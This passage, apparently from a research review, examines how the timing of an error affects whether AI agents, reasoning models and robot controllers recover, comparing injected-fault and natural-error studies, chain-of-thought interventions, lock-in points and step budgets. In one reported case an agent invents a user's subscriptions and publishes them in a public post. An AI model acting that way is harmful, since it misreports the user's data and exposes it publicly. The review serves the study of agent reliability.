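The science tasks follow a script, so after a fault at turn 8 of 10, the agent gets two more messages, each with its own question, and can't ask for another turn to check something. A phone agent chooses its next step, so it can press the back button, reopen a menu or try again until its budget runs out. Lack of time after a late fault should therefore do more harm in the science tasks, while a late phone error may still be easy to reverse.

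Injected and natural faults also occur for different reasons. Lyu and colleagues injected faults at turns whose information the task would use later, regardless of how well the agent was doing. Natural errors tend to happen where the task is difficult for the agent. If agents get through the first seven steps correctly and then fail at a hard one, sending them back to that step may not help much, because it is still hard. A small gain from rewinding would then be weak evidence of how much damage the error did.

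Recovery from natural errors also varies with the model that made them. In the human-labelled phone episodes, general-purpose models recovered from 61% of the errors made by Gemini Flash 3.0 but only 10% of those made by Qwen3-VL-2B. Differences in recovery between early and late errors may therefore partly reflect a different mix of models at each stage. In the science tasks, the researchers could plant the same type of fault at each position.

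Finally, the two studies compare damaged runs with different baselines. The science study uses complete clean runs, which succeeded about 90% of the time. The phone study uses fresh attempts started just before the error, and these succeeded less than half the time, so the success rate could fall further in the science study.

Both results could therefore be true of the same agent. The science experiments are more direct evidence of how much harm a planted fault does, but that evidence is weakened by uncertainty about which tasks were used for each fault position. The phone experiments mainly show how the value of two remedies changes during a run, and they are weak evidence that early errors are more harmful.

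### Robots disturbed at three depths

Robot experiments can vary timing more precisely because the experimenter can interrupt a movement at a chosen moment. In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These systems differ from the language-model agents described so far, but they also act in a loop and can fail after a disturbance.

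The researchers disturbed simulated robots 30%, 55% and 75% of the way through a phase of the task. In one set of tests, they changed the instruction while the robot was carrying out the old one, for example by naming a different object to pick up. In the second set, they knocked the arm off course, made it drop an object, or moved or tipped over the target object. The phase was the whole task when they knocked the arm, the approach to the object when they moved or tipped it, and the time spent carrying the object when they made the arm drop it.

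The table shows success rates without any added recovery method, averaged over three models for the changed instruction and seven for the physical disturbances:

| Disturbance | Shallow (30%) | Middle (55%) | Deep (75%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed instruction | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Arm knocked off course | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| Object dropped | 49% | 57% | 57% |
| Target moved | 17% | 13% | 11% |
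| Target tipped over | 12% | 10% | 13% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a collision does less harm when it comes later, while moving the target does more. This may be because a late collision leaves less of the task to finish, whereas moving the target late in the approach leaves the arm less time to adjust. These opposite trends are not visible in the average over all four disturbances, which goes from 25% to 26% to 27%, and Zhang and colleagues describe the models as nearly insensitive to the timing of physical disturbances.

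On average, changing the instruction does the most harm in the middle of a task, and the effect was extreme for one pair of tasks. The robot was stacking cubes when the instruction changed to picking up the cube it didn't need for the stack. The model π0.5 succeeded in 98% of runs when the change came early, 0% when it came in the middle and 99% when it came late. The other two models showed the same pattern, with success rates of 41%, 3% and 37% for π0 and 19%, 0% and 19% for GR00T N1.7. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

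Running out of time can't explain those failures, because the robots did far better after the deep change, which left even fewer steps. The researchers observe that a robot often keeps acting on the object it is already handling when the instruction changes. That would explain the result if the arm was handling a cube at the middle point and free at the other two, but the published figures don't show what the arm was doing. An experiment with only a shallow and a deep change would have found almost no timing effect in this task.

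The effect of timing also depended on the recovery method. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that detects the disturbance, moves the arm and any important objects to a position from which the model can continue normally, and then returns control to the model. With this method, π0.5 succeeded after 94% of shallow instruction changes, 93% of middle ones and 91% of deep ones. Without it, the rates were 60%, 19% and 28%.

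## Wrong steps planted early or late in a model's reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before it answers a hard question. An experimenter can stop this chain at any step, change a number or a sentence, and let the model continue from there. This gives exact control over the injection point and takes little computing time. One study described below produced more than 21,000 continuations from its main model in under two hours on a single graphics processor.

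An agent that edits the wrong file may later see a test fail, but a model working through a written problem gets no new information from outside. It can recover only by checking its own text against the question, which it can see throughout. An early fault therefore gives it no more chances than a late one to find contradicting evidence. Recovery is easier in one respect, though, because there is no damaged file or database to repair.

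### Early errors carry through more often

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran their main experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They took questions from GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and kept 7,691 that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then changed one step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the model's reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue.

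In one example, a step that should add 3 apples to 5 adds 7 instead, so the total changes from 8 to 12. The model may continue with 12, point out that the problem says 3, or write 8 without mentioning the error. Other faults assert a wrong answer with great confidence or reverse a conclusion.

The error carried through to a wrong final answer in 33.5% of cases when it came early, 27.4% when it came in the middle and 22.5% when it came late. Each kind of fault was inserted at all three positions, so the comparison uses largely the same questions, and a different mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between early and late.

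However, the number of steps left could explain this. Errors carried through in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and in 41.0% with nine or more. In a chain of fixed length, a later fault leaves fewer steps, so separating the effect of the fault's position from that of the number of steps left requires comparing chains of different lengths.

### The order changes when the steps left are equal

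Jia and Mu made that comparison for faults with three or four steps left. The last column below gives the chain length that each position implies. For example, if three steps are left after the 75% point, the whole chain has about 12 steps.

| Position of the wrong step | Errors carried through, all chains | Errors carried through, 3 or 4 steps left | Implied chain length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
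| 25% | 33.5% | 29.4% | 4 to 5 steps |
| 50% | 27.4% | 23.1% | 6 to 8 steps |
| 75% | 22.5% | 30.6% | 12 to 16 steps |

When roughly the same number of steps remain after the fault, early and late faults do about the same harm, and those in the middle do the least. But matching the faults this way means the three groups contain different chains, and probably different kinds of question.

Jia and Mu attribute the high late figure to this change in the mix. They argue that the late group contains many short chains from BIG-Bench Hard, where errors carry through more often in general. In the late group, the rate was 38.1% for BIG-Bench Hard, 25.9% for MMLU and 4.8% for GSM8K.

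The part about short chains doesn't fit the arithmetic. The late group has the longest chains and the early group the shortest, unless the remaining steps were counted in some unusual way. The mix of tasks could still be the cause, but checking this would require the same breakdown for the early and middle groups, which the paper doesn't give. It also doesn't give the size of each group, so some of the difference may be chance.

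The scores for BIG-Bench Hard are also less reliable than the others. Two human annotators rechecked 35 of its continuations that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that 40% had reached the right answer.

Early faults did the most harm overall, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did so because they were early. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a full test would hold position, number of steps left and difficulty fixed at the same time, and that they had too few cases for this.

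### Difficulty can hide a timing effect

Task difficulty mattered much more than the error's position. Errors carried through in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. To check that this wasn't due to different kinds of fault, the researchers changed numbers in a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, as they had on GSM8K, and errors carried through in 64.5% of cases.

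They then fitted a statistical model that used difficulty and fault type to predict whether an error would carry through. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of what the model could explain and fault type for 0.8%. The model did not include the fault's position, so these figures can't show whether difficulty matters more than timing. Fault type still made a large difference on the multistep arithmetic task, where false statements carried through in 18.6% of cases and changed numbers in 64.5%.

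The gap between GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard is 37 points, so even a modest change in the mix of tasks could be mistaken for a timing effect. If the early group's share of questions from BIG-Bench Hard were 30 percentage points higher than the late group's, and its share from GSM8K 30 points lower, that alone would produce an 11-point difference.

### When the last step is wrong

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about timing. They planted errors in GSM8K solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had the model resume from the faulty step. Each error was either a slightly altered number or a swapped operator, such as plus for minus.

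| Steps in the chain | Step changed | Steps left | Change | Drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Number | 14.64 points |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Number | 29.56 points |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Number | 51.69 points |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Operator | 17.91 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Operator | 56.78 points |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Operator | 43.97 points |

The researchers attribute the rise to what they call semantic commitment, arguing that as the chain grows, the model becomes tied to what it has written and less able to reconsider it.

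A simpler explanation is that nothing follows the last step. In the paper's example, a baker has 90 cookies left and bakes 30 more. If the planted error is 90 + 30 = 115 in the last step, the model only has to report the total, and it reports 115. If the error is a wrong division in the first step, the model still has to use the result, and it redoes the division before going on.

The operator errors allow a rough test of the two explanations. An error at step 2 lowers the score by 18 points when another step follows and by 44 when none does. The model has written one step before the error in both cases, so commitment that grows with the amount of text can't explain the difference. Comparing errors at the final step of two-step and three-step problems isolates the effect of extra text better, and there the drop is only 13 points larger with the additional earlier step. Both comparisons are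 between different problems, some with two steps and others with three.

The last-step explanation can't account for everything in the table. The drop for number errors doubles between step 2 and step 3 of a four-step chain, and neither is the last step. The cause could be commitment, or the model having one fewer step in which to reconsider.

A more serious problem is that the paper's appendix gives different results for what appears to be the same experiment. In the appendix, number errors cause drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points at steps 2, 3 and 4, which are nearly equal. An operator error in the last of two steps causes a drop of 69.67 points in the appendix but 43.97 in the main text. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its evidence for a steep rise is weak.

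The researchers also built a system that checks late steps more strictly. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it scored 86.9%, compared with 84.3% when it treated all steps alike. This gain doesn't favor either explanation, because a stricter check of the last step would help under both.

Jia and Mu's latest position was 75% of the way through the chain, so they seldom if ever changed the last step. Their depth curve falls through most of the chain but could still jump at the end. The two studies' results still differ before that point, and Jia and Mu don't report results by position for GSM8K alone, which would be the fairest comparison.

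### The answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested the last-step explanation more directly. He corrupted the first, middle or last third of a finished solution to a GSM8K question, then gave models the question and the solution and asked for the answer. These solutions usually end with a sentence that states the answer, so he repeated the test with that sentence removed.

When the solutions included the answer sentence, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 97% on intact solutions, 97% or 98% when the first or middle third was wrong, and 21% when the last third was wrong. Without that sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, while corrupting the middle third lowered it by about 6 points.

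In another test, Garcia paired right or wrong working with a right or wrong answer sentence. The same model answered correctly 95% of the time when only the working was wrong, and 40% of the time when only the answer sentence was wrong.

Errors at the start can also do the most harm. Garcia built 60 problems in which the opening steps define the quantities and the closing steps don't state the answer. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 80% of them when given intact solutions, 70% with the last third corrupted and 3% with the first third corrupted. In these tests, corruption matters most when it hits the text containing the information the model needs for its answer, and that text can be at either end.

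Larger models rely less on the answer sentence. Corrupting the last third lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 17 points, and Qwen2.5-32B followed a wrong answer sentence only 1% of the time. Garcia's models read a finished solution instead of continuing a broken one, so he measured something slightly different from recovery. The two tasks are nearly the same when the error is in the last step, though, because the model only has to state its answer.

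*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is even further from a test of recovery. The researchers added wrong steps before or after a correct chain of medical reasoning, then had another model, Qwen3-8B, rate the quality of the text from 0 to 1. Chains with the wrong steps first scored 0.540, and those with the wrong steps last scored 0.477.

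No model had to continue these chains, so the scores measure how a judge rates a text. The researchers suggest that a judge may give more weight to what it read most recently, or that a corrupted conclusion may undermine everything before it. Either explanation would fit Garcia's results without a model losing its ability to correct itself.

### False starts

Some of the strongest claims about early errors come from studies of reasoning models. These models are trained to reason at length, trying several approaches and checking their work. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied two small ones, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 60 competition maths problems. It counted everything before the first "Alternatively" in a model's reasoning as the first step.

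The researchers forced the DeepSeek model to answer right after this step. When that answer was wrong, the model's eventual accuracy was 40% lower on average. This is a correlation, and hard problems could cause both the wrong early answer and the wrong final answer. The gap remained when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, but the groups were broad.

The researchers also planted errors. They took the model's own correct conclusion, removed the sentences that announced the answer, changed the remaining answer by 1 or 10, and inserted the result as the first step of a new attempt. For the DeepSeek model, accuracy was 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, it was 71.4% and 37.0%.

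This fault is inserted early, but the inserted text is an almost complete solution in which only the final number is wrong. In the paper's example, a long geometry argument ends with 100 + 13 = 103. A model that accepts the argument has little reason to redo it, so the fault resembles Garcia's answer sentence as much as it does a mistake at the start of a solution.

A second test by Liao and colleagues used more natural mistakes. They used 53 wrong first steps written by the DeepSeek model, all chosen because that model and a larger related one had failed to recover from them. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or about two to six questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the best performer, lost nothing. These losses were much smaller than those caused by the altered conclusions, even though the researchers had selected errors that were hard to recover from. They planted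 no errors at later positions, so they can't show that the first step is the most vulnerable one.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, also inserted text only at the start of the model's reasoning. The text was rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. They mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

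The wrong solutions included a final answer, so they have the same ambiguity as Liao and colleagues' altered conclusions. But the opening of a line of reasoning can do harm even without an answer. The researchers also cut the unrelated reasoning to its first 10%, and the largest model did worse with this fragment than the smallest. In 28 of the 30 failures they read from the largest model, it had continued with the unrelated topic. The same models could usually identify such text as irrelevant when asked directly.

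Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text helped most when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

### Faults in a reasoning model's own chain

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, criticise that design because none of the inserted text comes from the model's own reasoning. They let nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, begin their own chains. They then interfered after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. The seven kinds of interference included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters and the opening of an unrelated chain. Each model continued eight times from every altered chain, for 2.9 million continuations in total.

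The models nearly always recovered. Early interference tended to do more harm than late, and the smallest model recovered least often. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning. These recovery rates come only from problems that every model had already solved.

On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after the fault also raised the recovery rate for the unrelated opening, by 20.5 points at the 10% mark and 6.7 points at the 90% mark. For a wrong step, it added less than one point at any position. Early timing therefore seems to matter more when the inserted text changes the subject than when it contains an ordinary mistake, although the benefit of adding "Wait" measures harm only indirectly.

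Recovery made the reasoning chains longer. They grew by an average of 41% when the wrong step came 10% of the way through and 68% when it came 90% of the way through. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, accounts for three quarters of the average increase across all positions, so the other models' chains may not grow more when the wrong step comes later.

In another test at the 30% mark, von Recum and colleagues had one model finish a reasoning chain that another had started. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% to 99% of cases, whichever model had written the beginning. The smallest model recovered in 65% to 68%. Recovery therefore depended far more on the ability of the model continuing the chain than on which model had started it.

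Jia and Mu found a similar benefit from reasoning training. On BIG-Bench Hard, errors carried through in 16.8% of cases for a DeepSeek reasoning model, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report how the error's position affected the DeepSeek model.

All these results come from open models, many of them small and now old. The commercial services that Liao and colleagues tried in 2025 didn't let users write directly into a model's reasoning, so the researchers put the faulty first step in the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results differed from the pattern in the open models. The researchers warn that a model may treat such text as part of the question, in which case the test no longer measures whether it can correct its own reasoning.

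## Work built on the fault before it is noticed

Unlike a model solving a written problem, an agent can leave behind files, database entries and messages that depend on its mistake. This dependent work is one of the main reasons to expect an early fault to do more harm than a late one.

In the settings-file example, the damage could build up as follows. At step 5, the search returns the path to the abandoned file, so the agent has a false belief but has changed nothing. At step 12, it writes the new option's default value into that file. At step 15, it writes a function that reads the value from the same file, and at step 18 it runs the function and gets the right value. This result seems to confirm the path, but only because the function reads from the same wrong file that the agent wrote to. A test of the whole program does not fail until step 31.

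### The delay before the agent notices

The amount of dependent work is determined by what the agent does between the injection point and the step at which it notices the fault. The number of steps between the two is the delay. The table shows four ways the example could go:

| Injection point | Agent notices the fault at | Delay | Writing steps that could depend on the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
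| Step 5 | Step 8, from a directory listing | 3 steps | 0 |
| Step 5 | Step 31, from a failed test | 26 steps | 20 |
| Step 20 | Step 31, from a failed test | 11 steps | 10 |
| Step 35 | Step 37, from a failed test | 2 steps | 1 |

The top two rows have the same injection point, but the agent has nothing to redo in one and up to twenty steps to redo in the other. The amount of dependent work therefore varies with the delay rather than the injection point. The delay is still only a rough guide, since an agent that spends 26 steps on an unrelated part of the program builds nothing on the fault.

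The injection point still has an indirect effect. A fault can't stay unnoticed for longer than the rest of the run, so one injected near the end can only go unnoticed briefly. If the agent tests its work only at the end, more time also passes before a test can catch an early fault. Work built on the fault should therefore make early faults worse mainly when they are silent and the agent checks its work late.

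An experimenter could separate the effect of timing from the effect of dependent work by planting the false path at steps 5, 20 and 35 and revealing it a fixed number of steps later each time. If dependent work causes the timing effect, faults with the same number of dependent writes should do similar harm at all three steps. Natural errors give less direct evidence, because nobody controls when the error occurs or when the agent notices it.

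### How long errors stay unnoticed

Agents notice many errors almost immediately. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 natural errors made by agents operating desktop programs and websites. Two language models drafted labels marking where each error began, where the agent visibly recognised it and where it removed the problem, and three researchers checked the labels. The agents removed 725 of the errors. Recovery took a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, and recognition typically came about one step after the error.

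In one of these runs, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. The screen showed the mistake straight away, and no later work depended on it.

Other recoveries took up to 78 steps. These times cover only errors the agents eventually fixed, so they probably understate how long errors usually last. In one set of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a median of 5.5 steps between the origin of a failure and its first symptom, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126.

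*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a run that shows how a long delay can develop. An agent using the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needed to look up a user's subscriptions in a finance app. The app listed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them and left at step 14 after viewing only the investments. At step 32 it wrote four invented subscriptions and their prices in a text document, which it saved at step 54. It then copied the list into a public post. The failure first became identifiable at step 64, when the agent published the post.

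By then, the screenshot from step 14 had dropped out of the agent's context, which held only the latest 20 screenshots. The agent could still compare the post with its own saved document, but they would match. It would have had to return to the finance app to find the error, and change both the document and the post to fix it.

### Repetition makes a wrong value harder to correct

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reusing a wrong number on a small scale. The experiment took maths problems that GPT-4 had solved correctly, changed a number in the model's reasoning by at most 3, and had it continue from there. A copying error changed a number that had already appeared correctly in the question or the reasoning. A calculation error changed a result where it first appeared. A propagated error changed a result both where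 it first appeared and where the reasoning used it again.

The table shows how often GPT-4 still reached the right answer on each of four sets of problems:

| Problem set | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 99% | 78% | 33% |
| ASDiv | 97% | 74% | 53% |
| SVAMP | 98% | 77% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79% | 26% |

Repeating the wrong value once lowered recovery by 22 to 52 points. The researchers think the repetition gives the model more evidence that the value is right. After a copying error, by contrast, the model can look up the correct number because it is still in the text.

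One of their examples also shows why correcting the original value may not be enough. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 in both places. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to calculate that Daisy had $173, then used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum. Its total was $398 instead of $400 because Daisy's amount was still wrong.

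Two differences other than repetition could each account for part of the drop. A propagated error requires a problem that uses the same result twice, and the model resumes later in its reasoning than it does after a single calculation error.

### A wrong argument in the first tool call

A fault that the agent never notices can also ruin a task, even if very little work is built on it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in the first tool call of a run, after the model wrote the call but before the tool received it. A request for the weather in London might become a request for Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The altered call was valid, so the tool returned a normal result for the wrong city or date.

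Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the fault and one without, from seven models using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. The fault raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Many runs never executed the altered call, either because the agent answered without using a tool or because its calls were malformed. Among the 376 pairs in which the faulted run made at least one call and every call was valid, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Because that group was selected by what happened after the injection, the larger increase describes those pairs but is not a reliable estimate of the fault's effect.

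Agents completed 516 tasks correctly without the fault but failed 286 of them with it. In 157 of those failures, the agent made the necessary kind of call but never repeated it with the right argument. In nearly all of these cases, the agent's own argument had been correct before Gurram changed it. To recover, the agent only had to notice that the result was for the wrong city and repeat the call.

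In this experiment, detecting the fault seems to have been a bigger obstacle than undoing later work. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini, and the prompt didn't show them which arguments each tool accepted. Gurram also tested only the first call, so the results can't show whether the same fault would do less harm in a later call.

### From the decisive error to lock-in

Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed timeline of how coding agents fail. Their 1,794 runs cover 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with seven models each working in three harnesses. For the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the decisive error, the lock-in point, and the first observable sign that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

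| Point in a failed run | Median step |
| --- | --- |
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | About 12 |
| First observable sign, if any | About 16 |
| End of run | 27 |

The recovery window is the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in. Its median is one step, although the medians for the two events are about five steps apart. These figures can differ because the windows vary widely in length. Of the failed runs, 39.1% had no window, 43.9% had a window of at least three steps, and 20% (239 runs) had one of more than ten.

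In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. At step 2, its `cd` command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and began building the site in the wrong directory. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6. The agent kept writing pages without an error until step 23, when Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

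Failed and successful runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (72% and 74%). But in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in, the point at which recovery becomes impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that acting on a signal matters more than receiving one. However, the comparison favors successful runs, because they never reach lock-in and so a response at any step counts. In failed runs, only responses before lock-in count, and the first signal often comes later than that, so some of these runs may have had no signal to act on in time.

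In 71% of successful runs, the agent overcame at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful attempts at recovery took 12. The recoveries may have been shorter because less work depended on the error. But an unsuccessful attempt can also continue until the agent gives up or the run ends, so its length partly reflects the agent's persistence.

In 24% of failed runs, agents spent most of their steps after lock-in repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. Dependent work makes this mistake more likely, because a symptom may appear far from its cause. *HerAgent* (2026), which studies agents that set up software environments, describes such a case. When a tool failed in the fifth stage of a setup, versions of the agent that repaired one command at a time tended to work on that tool, but the cause was in the third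 stage, where the agent had installed and built the software the tool relied on.

An outside observer may not notice much sooner. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each of 600 runs, cut at several points, and asked whether the run had locked in. Even when given the task's requirements, the model identified only 28.8% of the cases where the run had locked in. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

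The original runs used models from 2025, and none of the 21 combinations of model and harness passed more than 45% of the tasks. Newer models may notice errors earlier or repair them more easily, so the median window of one step may not apply to them.

### Lock-in is judged in hindsight

The annotators already knew how each run ended when they marked its lock-in point. In the website example, the pages may have been fine except for their location, so moving them into the repository when Git reported the problem at step 23 might have been enough. Another attempt from step 7 could also have succeeded.

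Restarting the agent from different steps gives a more direct test. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 107 failed coding runs and estimated the chance of success from each restored step. They also had four language models mark the first mistake in each run. For 66% of these labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. This doesn't directly test the human-checked labels of Zhao and colleagues, because these labels came from models alone and marked mistakes rather than lock-in. But it shows that a step can look decisive in the record without changing the agent's chance of success.

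*PIVOT* (2026) used restarts to locate lock-in in failed travel plans. The researchers kept progressively more of each failed plan and had a model complete the rest. They defined lock-in by the last point from which the model could still satisfy the constraint that the original plan had broken. Of the 20 cases they could label, 14 locked in partway through, 4 at the first step and 2 at the last. This supports the idea that a run often becomes hard to save before its end, but the sample is small. The method is also noisy, since a single restart from each point placed lock-in within one step of the majority result in only 63% of cases.

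### Recent errors and errors that have spread

Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, compared errors from the latest round of tool calls with errors that had affected several rounds. In their benchmark, an agent plans a task as a graph of dependencies between tool calls and can make independent calls in parallel. The researchers gave models a partly completed plan containing errors and the latest tool results, then asked for a diagnosis and a revised plan. The 10,626 cases include errors from real runs and errors they planted.

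Another language model graded most aspects of the response on a scale from 0 to 100, including the diagnosis, the structure of the new plan and whether the repair was efficient. The researchers also checked whether the new plan went on to complete the task. Averaged over the 17 model configurations tested, the results were:

| Measure | Errors in the latest round only | Errors that had spread | Difference |
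| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of diagnosis and repair | 57.6 | 54.9 | −2.6 points |
| Tasks completed | 93.0% | 92.3% | −0.7 points |

The spread of a fault into later work lowered the quality score for every model, by as much as 6.7 points for GPT-4o but only 1.0 for GPT-5.2. Task completion barely changed. The cases where the fault had spread also contained extra errors that the researchers or the original agent had introduced in later rounds, so the effect of spread alone may be even smaller than the differences in the table.

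These results suggest that dependent work does not always make recovery much harder. But the graph gave each model a list of dependencies that an ordinary agent would have to work out for itself. The tools were also simulated, so a model could often recover by repeating calls, whereas an agent that has edited a repository may also have to undo its edits.

### Why changes to the environment matter more than reads

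An agent that reads the wrong file forms a false belief but leaves the environment intact, whereas an agent that writes to the wrong file may have to undo the change. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly reads and writes were each associated with failure in simulated airline and retail customer service. They counted how many more or fewer of each a run contained than a successful reference run. A write is any action that changes the environment, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Writes made up only 14% to 18% of steps.

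The table shows how much each extra or missing action reduced the odds of success, holding the other kind of action fixed:

| Model | Tasks | Reduction per write | Reduction per read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

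These are reductions in the odds of success, not in the success rate. If a run had a 90% chance of success, a 96% reduction in the odds would lower that chance to about 26%, and a 19% reduction would lower it to about 88%.

Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark scores a run. As Gurram notes, it checks the final state of the database. An extra read can't change that state, but an extra write can. The analysis also counts actions without checking their content, so it misses a refund of the wrong amount if the number of writes is right.

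A faulty read can also cause the harmful write. If an agent looks up the wrong booking and then cancels it, the regression links the failure to the cancellation, although the mistake began with the lookup. The table therefore can't show that faults in reads are harmless. It fits the simpler explanation that a false belief causes most of its harm once the agent acts on it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's context from the changes it has made to the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but some outside changes can't be reversed. Even ordinary changes may be hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found in experiments with files, Git repositories and databases that recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. Restoring an old copy of a file, for example, can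 also erase correct edits made after the fault.

An agent can repair a fault without discarding all its later work if it knows which steps depend on the fault. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces the steps that depend on a false entry in an agent's memory, keeps those that other trusted information supports, and reruns affected steps that matter to the answer. If only three of the 26 steps after a fault depend on it, the other 23 can stay. The method can't reverse permanent outside effects, such as an email the agent has already sent.

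A late fault has less work to spoil, but the order of reads and writes can offset this advantage. An agent that reads first and writes later may have several steps in which to notice an early fault before it does any damage. If a late fault changes the amount of a payment just before the agent sends it, the agent has no time to notice.

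## The steps left after the fault

A late fault leaves the agent fewer steps to recover before its step budget runs out. Whether the step limit makes late faults worse depends on what the fault destroys and whether the agent notices it before finishing.

### When the injection point changes the total

Let L be the length of a clean run and B the step budget. The fault enters at step k, the agent notices it D steps later, and undoing the damage takes U steps. Suppose the agent has to discard everything it did between the fault and the moment of noticing, but can keep its earlier work. It then spends k steps on good work, D on wasted work and U on undoing that work, and it still has L − k steps of the task to do:

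k + D + U + (L − k) = L + D + U.

The injection point doesn't affect whether the agent has enough steps to recover. The fault adds D + U steps wherever it enters, and the agent has enough if D + U is no more than B − L, the number of spare steps.

The fault's position matters again in two cases. If D is greater than L − k, the agent finishes before it notices the fault. If the fault destroys earlier work, for example by deleting the agent's working folder, the agent also has to redo up to k steps, which raises the total to as much as L + k + D + U.

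In the 40-step settings-file task, suppose the budget is 60 steps and undoing the damage takes 2:

| Work lost | Fault enters at | Steps needed to notice | Total steps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the fault | Step 5 | 15 | 57 | Success |
| After the fault | Step 35 | 15 | 40 | Agent submits faulty work, 20 steps unused |
| All earlier work | Step 5 | 0 | 47 | Success |
| All earlier work | Step 35 | 0 | 77 | Over budget |
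| After the fault | Step 5 | 26 | 68 | Over budget |

The fourth row is the only one where the agent fails to recover from a late fault because it runs out of steps. An agent that detects such a fault at once has enough steps left to recover if the fault occurs by step 18. In the second row, the agent stops at step 40 because it treats the work as done, so a budget of 600 steps would make no difference.

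In the last row, a test at step 31 exposes a false path from step 5. The same test would catch a fault from step 20 after 11 steps, for a total of 53 steps, which is within the budget. If agents test their work at a fixed point, a step limit can therefore hurt recovery from early faults more than recovery from late ones.

### How a tight budget flattens the depth curve

The time an agent takes to notice a fault varies from run to run. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that it has a 5% chance of noticing at each step and that the fault spoils only later work. To recover, it must notice within L − k steps, before it finishes, and within B − L − U steps, while it can still afford the repair. Its chance of recovery is then:

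| Step budget | Fault at step 5 | Fault at step 20 | Fault at step 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77 or more | 83% | 64% | 23% |
| 60 | 60% | 60% | 23% |
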